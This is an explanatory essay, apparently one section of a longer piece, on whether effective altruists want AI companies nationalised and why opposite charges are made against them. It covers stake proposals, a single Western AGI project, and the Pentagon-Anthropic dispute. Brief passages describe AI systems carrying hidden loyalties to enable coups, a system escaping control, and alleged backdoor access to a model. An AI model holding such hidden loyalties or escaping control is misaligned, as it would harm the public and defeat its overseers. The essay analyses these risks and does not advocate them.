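Licensing, which Alstott and Altman proposed in 2023, isn't nationalisation, because the company keeps its owners and profits and still decides what to build.

A government that owns part of an AI company doesn't necessarily control it. Anthropic's founders keep just over half of the votes on general matters, so a government with half of the other shares would have only about a quarter of the votes, unless the law that gave it the shares also changed the voting rules.

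### Calls for public ownership

Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take a half stake in each of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax paid in stock. Security Boulevard's *Senator Sanders Wants to Own AI Companies* (2026), a hostile article, says the government would also get board seats and voting rights. A company that paid in new shares would have to double its share count, which would halve every existing owner's stake. Half of Anthropic was worth about $750 billion at its flotation price.

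Sanders's argument is about wealth and democracy. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* quotes the New York Times essay in which he asked whether "a handful of billionaires" would determine the future of humanity.

Trump liked part of the idea. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* quotes him as saying that month that he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart" on economics. Trump planned to meet the heads of AI companies about federal stakes, and Masnick (2026) cites later reports that OpenAI was discussing giving the government 5%. There were precedents for such stakes. The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* mentions Intel and U.S. Steel, and Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the White House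 already had some kind of stake in 20 companies.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to go much further. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), a column published on 30 October, he described AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't be left to hold. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, perhaps because France had paid owners large sums when it nationalised industries in the 1980s. He answered in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners "should get nothing".

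Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president put the government's orders ahead of other customers' for national defence. About a year earlier, in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in Forever Wars, he had admitted that the Act might not allow outright nationalisation. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman couldn't seize the steel industry, and a year later Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse. Ackerman therefore suggested waiting for the AI bubble to burst, when the government could pay failing companies rates "just pennies shy of confiscatory" or put them into receivership. Taking a healthy company for nothing would be harder still, since the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation for private property the government takes.

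Others on the left disagree about whether public ownership would help. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going beyond the half stake Senator Sanders proposes. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) answers that employers use AI to make labour cheaper, and that changing the owner would not stop them. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders reject the senator's plan, but their *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that the government should take over the companies if investors lose faith in them.

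None of these advocates has a known tie to effective altruism. Ackerman scorns Hubinger for working at Anthropic while seeing a serious chance that AI kills everyone, and calls this "capitalist nihilism". But he uses Hubinger's estimate of that chance to argue for seizing the companies, so his column is decent evidence for Sacks's claim. It is no evidence for Verdon's, because Hubinger didn't ask for a seizure.

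Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, told other technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized", Fortune (2026) reports. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes remarks in which he gives a different cause for the danger, companies that threaten white-collar jobs and fail the military.

### Aschenbrenner's national project

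The best-known forecast of a government takeover came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had ties to effective altruism and worked for FTX's charitable fund before he joined OpenAI. In June 2024, after OpenAI had fired him, he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on how soon superintelligence might arrive. He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that the government would decide to commit fully to one.

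His argument was mainly about security. He thought a start-up could not keep its models from Chinese spies, and that a weapon as powerful as superintelligence belonged under a military chain of command. He presented most of this as a prediction, but he also thought private companies would handle superintelligence worse than the government would, so it is fair to count him as a supporter. He imagined the companies working with the government much as aircraft makers work with the Pentagon, and didn't expect the government to confiscate them.

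The forecast looks half right so far. Officials have discussed taking stakes in AI companies and have threatened to use emergency powers, but there is no national project. The Manhattan Project is also a poor guide to how a national project would begin, because in 1942 there was no large private atomic industry to absorb, whereas frontier AI has tens of thousands of workers and more than $1 trillion of private money behind it.

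Altman, who is not an effective altruist, has said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that nationalisation didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism.

### Would one project be safer than several?

Researchers close to effective altruism have examined this question in more detail than most of their accusers. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson work at Forethought, a small research group that also includes MacAskill. Their 2024 Forethought paper, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, considers what would change if a single project replaced the competing companies of the United States and its allies.

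They expected less racing between Western developers, but perhaps not much less, since regulation could also restrain companies and competition sometimes makes them safer. The race with China could ease or intensify. If the United States pooled all its computing power, it might build a big enough lead to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by pooling its own, and a project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China would be hard to pause.

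The effect on security was also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would be a more tempting target, and spies might start trying to steal its models sooner.

Hadshar and Davidson were more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no rivals with the expertise to expose its abuses or an incentive to sell the public something better, and it would probably work more closely with the president than any of several companies would. They thought this would make a coup easier. They concluded that centralising was "probably net bad", but stressed how unsure they were, and said that anyone very confident it would be good "shouldn't be".

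They expanded on the worry about coups in a 2025 paper with Lukas Finnveden. Someone who wants to seize power today needs the help of soldiers and officials, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems could replace many of those people and might obey whoever controls them. The paper describes three routes: a leader openly makes the systems loyal to one person, someone builds in a loyalty that others can't detect, or a small group keeps the most capable systems to itself. If there is only one leading project, all three look easier for the people running it.

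One objection is that every extra project is another chance to build a system that escapes control. If each of $n$ projects independently has a probability $q$ of doing so, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If $q$ is 5%, the risk is 18.5% with four projects and 5% with one. The gap is smaller if the projects use similar methods, because they would then tend to fail or succeed together.

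The answer also depends on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. Suppose a single project would cut that risk by a tenth but add two percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the AI risk starts at 10%, centralising lowers it by only one point, which is less than the two points it adds to the risk of dictatorship. Someone who starts from 50% would see a five-point reduction and might reasonably want the single project. Verdon's suspicion therefore has some basis, since centralisation can look better to people who are more alarmed about AI.

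Hadshar and Davidson didn't accept that centralisation was inevitable. They pointed out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can both recover their costs. A government could stop a leader from pulling far ahead by making it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. If there had to be a central project, they suggested it might do only the basic training and safety testing, and leave private companies to adapt and sell the models.

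### An international laboratory

The best evidence for the nationalisation charge comes from one of the movement's founders. MacAskill (2026), in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, wrote in January that he tentatively thought it feasible and desirable for governments to develop AGI together, and attached a plain-English draft treaty. Critics can fairly cite this as a proposal to put the most important AI project under state control.

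This research doesn't look much like a master plan, however. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which gathers it, says the group doesn't currently plan to pursue most of the work. MacAskill published his note openly, years after the companies began issuing warnings. His idea also differs from Aschenbrenner's, since one president would find it harder to turn a project run by several governments against the public. But governments may not agree quickly in an emergency, and the laboratory would still hold enormous power if it had no rivals.

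Other campaigners had already proposed something similar. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis outlined a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The other proposal from groups around the movement that comes close to nationalisation is the Center for AI Policy's failed bill, which would have let an official seize hardware in an emergency. Neither plan would have had the United States buy or confiscate the AI companies as operating businesses, as Sanders and Ackerman want.

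### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government tried to force Anthropic, the frontier AI company that critics most often link to effective altruism, to do as it wanted. The military had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

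On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused and called the threats "inherently contradictory", because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that Claude was essential to it. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

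| Power | Purpose | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | To make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions | Hegseth threatened to use it but chose other measures |
| Trump's order to federal agencies | To end all federal use of Anthropic's products | A California judge ruled it unlawful on 27 August |
| Supply-chain designation under military procurement law, with a ban on contractors' dealings | To cut Anthropic off from defence contractors, even for unrelated work | The same judge ruled both unlawful |
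| Designation under a 2018 supply-chain security law | To keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contracts | A federal appeals court upheld it 2–1 on 25 September |

The California judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo, and the Pentagon had backed away from the memo's main claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude once the military was using it. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after the designation, telling Anthropic that "we are very close here". The judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

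The appeals court in Washington was considering a different law and was more willing to trust the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon go on removing Claude from its systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

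The Pentagon's supporters have a serious argument about who should decide how the country fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, says a company can't embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". But this is an argument for buying from another company, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch. It is a much weaker argument for forcing Anthropic to supply what it had refused to supply, or for punishing it for refusing.

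This fell short of full nationalisation, since Hegseth never asked for shares, and most of what the government did pushed Anthropic away. But if he had carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, he would have taken direct control over how a frontier company's main product could be used. He had accused Anthropic of hiding behind effective altruism, and Anthropic went to court to resist him. The lawsuit is hard to reconcile with Verdon's "plan", at least if the plan was Anthropic's. It is weaker evidence about effective altruists elsewhere, because almost any company would resist such a threat to its business.

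### A right to halt

Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, has suggested giving governments a right to halt AI as an alternative to nationalisation. Officials could stop a company's AI but would have no say in what the company built or whom it served, and the owners would keep the company. This would address the fear of losing control of a system without giving a president control of the only leading AI project. It would not give the public the share of profits that Sanders wants, and it would not have given Hegseth the use of Claude that he wanted.

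A government could still abuse the power to shut a company down. An official could threaten to use it unless the company drops a restriction or a lawsuit, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that this risk is real. It therefore matters who has to approve a halt and what evidence they need. A court hearing, as in Anthropic's leaked draft, offers better protection against a vindictive official than the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, but it could be too slow if a dangerous system were already spreading.

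## Why are opposite charges made against the same movement?

Critics accuse effective altruists of both advertising AI and trying to stop it, and of both shielding AI companies from competition and wanting the state to take them over. Most of these charges could be true of one person at the same time, even though they sound contradictory. A shareholder in Anthropic can want Anthropic regulated, just as a restaurant owner can want kitchen inspections. A shareholder can even want a ban, and Tallinn has funded both Anthropic and MIRI.

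### Which charges can be true together

The table takes the harshest version of each charge, as a claim about what someone wants, and compares the charges in pairs.

| Could this person also want... | Rules that favour one company? | A ban on AI development? | Nationalisation? | To go easy on the companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who warns about AI in order to sell it | Yes | No | Only if the state pays a good price | Yes |
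| Someone who wants rules that favour one company | – | Only if the ban preserves that company's lead | Only if the state chooses that company | Yes |
| Someone who wants a ban on AI development | – | – | Yes | Only if they keep quiet about the ban |
| Someone who wants nationalisation | – | – | – | Only if their friends stay in charge |

Only one of the ten pairs is impossible, because a person who sincerely wants AI development to end can't be warning about AI to bring its developers more business.

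Even that conflict disappears if the hype charge is about effects instead of motives. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that well-meaning academics and campaigners who talk about extinction can accidentally promote companies' interests by making the technology look powerful and helping with recruitment and investment. They mostly assert these benefits without demonstrating them, and there is little evidence that warnings attract ordinary investors. But if they are right, a campaigner could promote AI while sincerely trying to ban it.

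Opposite charges can also arise because people change their minds. Justen writes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that around 1998 Yudkowsky called "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible" the interim meaning of life. Yudkowsky now wants an international ban. Someone who accused him of speeding up AI and someone who accused him of trying to stop it could both be right if they were describing different decades.

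### Effective altruists disagree with one another

The simplest explanation is that the opposite charges describe different people. Justen, who works at a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds, says Anthropic is the issue that most clearly divides those who fear AI. People close to Yudkowsky tend to see it as another company building a dangerous technology, and a hypocritical one. People close to Open Philanthropy tend to see it as a cautious developer that can study the best models, press rivals to raise their standards, and alert governments if something goes wrong. The first group campaigns for a ban while the second takes jobs at Anthropic, so an outsider who thinks they are one organisation will naturally suspect it of lying about one of these activities.

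The accusations about China fit this explanation well, because each exaggerates something that people in or near the movement do. In the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed, who has studied the AI safety community, traces much of AI safety to American hostility towards China. Some of Olvera's colleagues do work to stop people evading export controls. Influencers on X have called effective altruists stooges of the Chinese Communist Party, and MIRI does want China to help lead a coalition against large training runs.

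Disagreement can't explain why the same man faces opposite charges, though. Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators, which would make Dario Amodei a cynical businessman. A year later, Curi and Caputo report, Trump's allies were making Amodei the face of AI "doomerism", which implies that he believes his own warnings.

The charges conflict partly because Amodei's position is conditional. He would like everyone to slow down, but he keeps building and selling AI as long as others don't. He can therefore look like a businessman to people who look at his sales and like someone who wants to hold the industry back to people who read his essays. Critics have some reason to distrust this position, because it lets a company head call for restraint without practising it.

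### The label covers different people

Critics of Coefficient Giving, Anthropic and PauseAI can each have good evidence. Their charges conflict only if a reader assumes that "effective altruists" refers to the same people in each one.

"AI safety" is just as ambiguous. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers and sorted the dangers they addressed into eight types. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, such as mislabeled training data, which have no obvious connection to extinction or effective altruism. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that if people equate safety with existential risk, those who doubt that risk will also resist ordinary safety measures.

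The review's method partly produced this result. The review searched for words beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", and engineers often use "robust" for systems that cope with noisy data. It also left out LessWrong and similar forums, where much of the argument about extinction takes place. The review is therefore good evidence that the term covers a lot of ordinary engineering, but a poor guide to how much of the field is about existential risk.

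Clearer definitions would not settle everything, because some critics make opposite charges against much the same people. Gebru complained that rich donors who feared AI had funded the laboratories racing to build it, while Sacks complained that such donors had paid to turn the public against it. The donors they name overlap, and each complaint has some truth in it, since people such as Tallinn paid for both.

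### Opponents look alike from a distance

Psychologists have found that people tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own, a bias called outgroup homogeneity. In a 1980 experiment, George Quattrone and Edward Jones showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a video of a student making a choice, such as whether to wait alone or with others. The participants estimated how many students at that student's university would make the same choice. They generalised more readily when the student in the video attended the other university.

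Later experiments have generally found a modest effect, and members of small groups sometimes see their own side as more uniform. But people can be badly wrong about who belongs to a political group. The political scientists Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood found in 2018 that Americans thought 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year; the real figure was about 2%. An investor who has read Yudkowsky's essay about airstrikes may make the same kind of mistake about effective altruists, and so may a socialist who has mostly heard about Anthropic's share price.

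Attempts to map the debate have identified a growing number of groups. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) counted three. Justen describes five "tribes" and several groups that don't quite qualify. Justen also divides Trump's supporters into technology investors who oppose regulation and a populist base that distrusts big tech. In July 2025 the populists joined Democrats to defeat a measure that would have punished states for regulating AI, in a Senate vote of 99 to 1.

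Bristow and colleagues think any short list of camps is misleading. They name at least nine questions that divide people, including whether AI will soon do most useful work and whether open models will be dangerous. Nine yes-or-no questions allow 512 combinations of answers. Many would be rare, because people who agree on one question often agree on others, but two or three labels still can't describe the rest.

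Some critics lump opposing groups together. *Effective obfuscation*, published in the newsletter Citation Needed, treats effective altruism and effective accelerationism as "a thin philosophical veneer" over the technology industry's usual impulses. People on the safety side also lump different groups together. Justen's term "Bluesky AI" covers both researchers who documented racial bias in facial recognition and people who mainly object to how much water data centres use.

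However, critics who see a bloc have some grounds for it. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied AI safety as an "epistemic community", which *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) defines as a network of experts with recognised competence in a subject and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Their paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, found that effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety had brought several communities together. The ideas spread through career advice and online forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. According to a summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the researchers also saw a small group with outsized influence on policy, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone would end up thinking alike.

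The advantages that make such a community effective can also make it look sinister. *Activism by the AI Community* lists access to top decision-makers and early influence over the terms of a debate among the conditions that help experts persuade governments. Politico's reports about congressional fellows portrayed very similar access and influence as a scandal.

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly write papers with others in their own field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the computer scientists Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on either subject from 12 conferences. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Just 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the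 share of collaborations within one field rose to 90.7%, so contact between the fields depends heavily on those authors.

That is decent evidence that safety researchers mostly work with one another, but 51% of the authors in the network had used terms from both fields, so the headline figure overstates how separate the camps are. Many of the researchers studied are not effective altruists, and co-authors can still disagree about whether to ban AI.

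Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that the separation arose because people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, losing some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how the field has since widened, partly in response to critics, to include subjects such as technical AI governance. The critics' description of a bloc was therefore more accurate a few years ago than it is now.

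### Linking a policy to an unpopular group

Politicians can attack a proposal by tying it to people their audience dislikes. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published experiments in which students judged a welfare plan after learning which party supposedly backed it. They tended to follow their party even when the plan went against their usual views. An official who doesn't want to argue about safety testing might therefore do better by calling it an effective altruist idea.

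This helps explain why the memo that circulated in the White House as part of the government's campaign dwelt on shrimp and veganism, which have no bearing on whether an AI model needs an audit. It also explains why the charges don't have to be consistent. A campaign meant to make people dislike a group can call its members both cynical salesmen and fanatics, because both descriptions are unflattering.

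This explanation is harder to apply to effective altruism, because few voters had feelings about it, whereas Cohen's students already had feelings about the two parties. Scribner called it an "obscure philosophy" when the campaign began. Its obscurity may have helped officials, who could define the group before most people had heard of it, but they then had to create the dislike as well as use it. The explanation also doesn't fit early critics such as Gebru, who was attacking the movement in 2022, before there was any major AI safety bill to discredit.

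A survey could measure how well the tactic works. Researchers would describe the same bill to three randomly assigned groups. They would tell the first that effective altruists support it, the second that AI safety researchers support it, and the third nothing about its supporters. If support were no lower in the first group than in the others, calling the bill's supporters effective altruists would be doing it little harm.

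In 2024 Bristow and colleagues observed that the debate about AI was not yet entirely partisan. They warned that it might become so, and that this would lead to deadlock over regulation and online culture wars. The Pentagon's "Americanism, not effective altruism" post two years later fits the warning about culture wars. The warning about deadlock has held up less well, since California and New York both passed safety laws in the meantime.

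### Guarded language

The movement has also given people reasons to suspect it. Members once advised one another to talk to newcomers about malaria nets before AI. Anthropic plays down its origins, and Karnofsky's preferred policy was much stricter than the one he worked on. People who learn that a group says less than it thinks will guess at the rest, and their guesses will differ. A socialist may suspect a hidden profit motive, and a libertarian a hidden plan for government control.

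Some people in AI safety may instead overstate their beliefs about the danger. Many of the most pessimistic campaigners speak as if disaster were nearly certain. After many conversations with people in the field, Olvera believes that more of them see a real but smaller chance and express certainty to spur people to act. Olvera adds that much of AI safety, and the rest of the movement, considers this ungrounded and dishonest. Olvera's claim rests on one person's impressions, but if it is right, it supports a version of the hype charge in which campaigners exaggerate to save lives rather than to sell anything.

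Effective altruists and others in this dispute have been guarded. Bristow and colleagues withheld the names of everyone who commented on their paper, and some of their references, because the subject was so sensitive.

The most open people don't attract the least suspicion, so secrecy is not its main cause. MIRI publishes the treaty it wants, and Coxon told a magazine what he hoped to do next, but critics attacked both. MacAskill published his plan for an international laboratory, and it is now the best evidence for the nationalisation charge. Much of what the critics know comes from the movement's own grant records and forum posts. Being candid can give opponents material, which may be one reason some organisations stopped doing it. But people who find such information for themselves years later usually think worse of it than if the organisation had told them.

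### One investment, three accusations

Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, and critics can use that one fact to support three different charges.

| Charge | How the stake seems to prove it | What else a critic would need |
|---|---|---|
| Hype | They profit if warnings make Anthropic look powerful | Messages or plans that connect grants for warnings with the value of the shares, and customers or investors whom the warnings persuaded |
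| Regulatory capture | They fund groups that want rules Anthropic can easily follow | Evidence that the donors or Anthropic shaped those rules, and that the rules cost rivals more |
| Infiltration | The movement bought its way into a leading AI company | Votes or appointments that let them direct the company, or staff who acted on their instructions |

A more charitable explanation is that they wanted a careful company to exist. This explanation also needs evidence, for example that they turned down a less careful company with equally good prospects.

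The investment barely helps distinguish between these explanations, because all of them predict it. Suppose 60% of investors who mainly wanted profit would have bought the shares, and 50% of those who mainly wanted influence over AI. The purchase then favours profit over influence by a factor of only 1.2. The couple's later transfer of the stake to a non-profit is more informative. If 10% of the profit-seekers and 40% of the influence-seekers would have given the stake away, the transfer favours influence by a factor of four. Together the two facts favour influence by a little over three to one. These percentages are invented, but the gap between the second pair is plausible, since someone who mainly wanted to be richer would be unlikely to give up a fortune.

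The transfer doesn't clear them of the other two charges. Someone could still want Anthropic to win for reasons other than personal wealth, and the infiltration charge is about influence. The best evidence for that charge is the seat that Open Philanthropy's Muehlhauser once held on Anthropic's board, rather than the shares. But a critic would have to show that he used the seat to serve the donors, and one director among four could not have controlled the company.

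### Does being attacked from both sides prove anything?

Being attacked from both left and right is weak evidence that a movement is doing something right, though people in that position sometimes draw that conclusion. Anyone who isn't at one end of a debate has critics on both sides. Suppose three people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 60%. The first will call the second an alarmist, and the third will call the second complacent, whatever the true figure is.

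The criticisms may not be opposites. Effective altruists could have made the AI race worse by helping to create Anthropic and also supported a law that doesn't work. Criticism from both sides therefore doesn't show that the movement has the balance about right.

Good faith is not a defence against these charges. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, whose article Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) summarised, thinks that AI doomers and accelerationists both sincerely believe their plans could affect the future of countless people. Since they recommend opposite things, at least one side must be wrong despite its sincerity.

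When two charges really contradict each other, at least one must be false. For example, one critic might say that a campaigner warns about AI only to sell it, while another says the same campaigner truly wants it banned. The contradiction doesn't justify dismissing both charges, because one of them may still be true.
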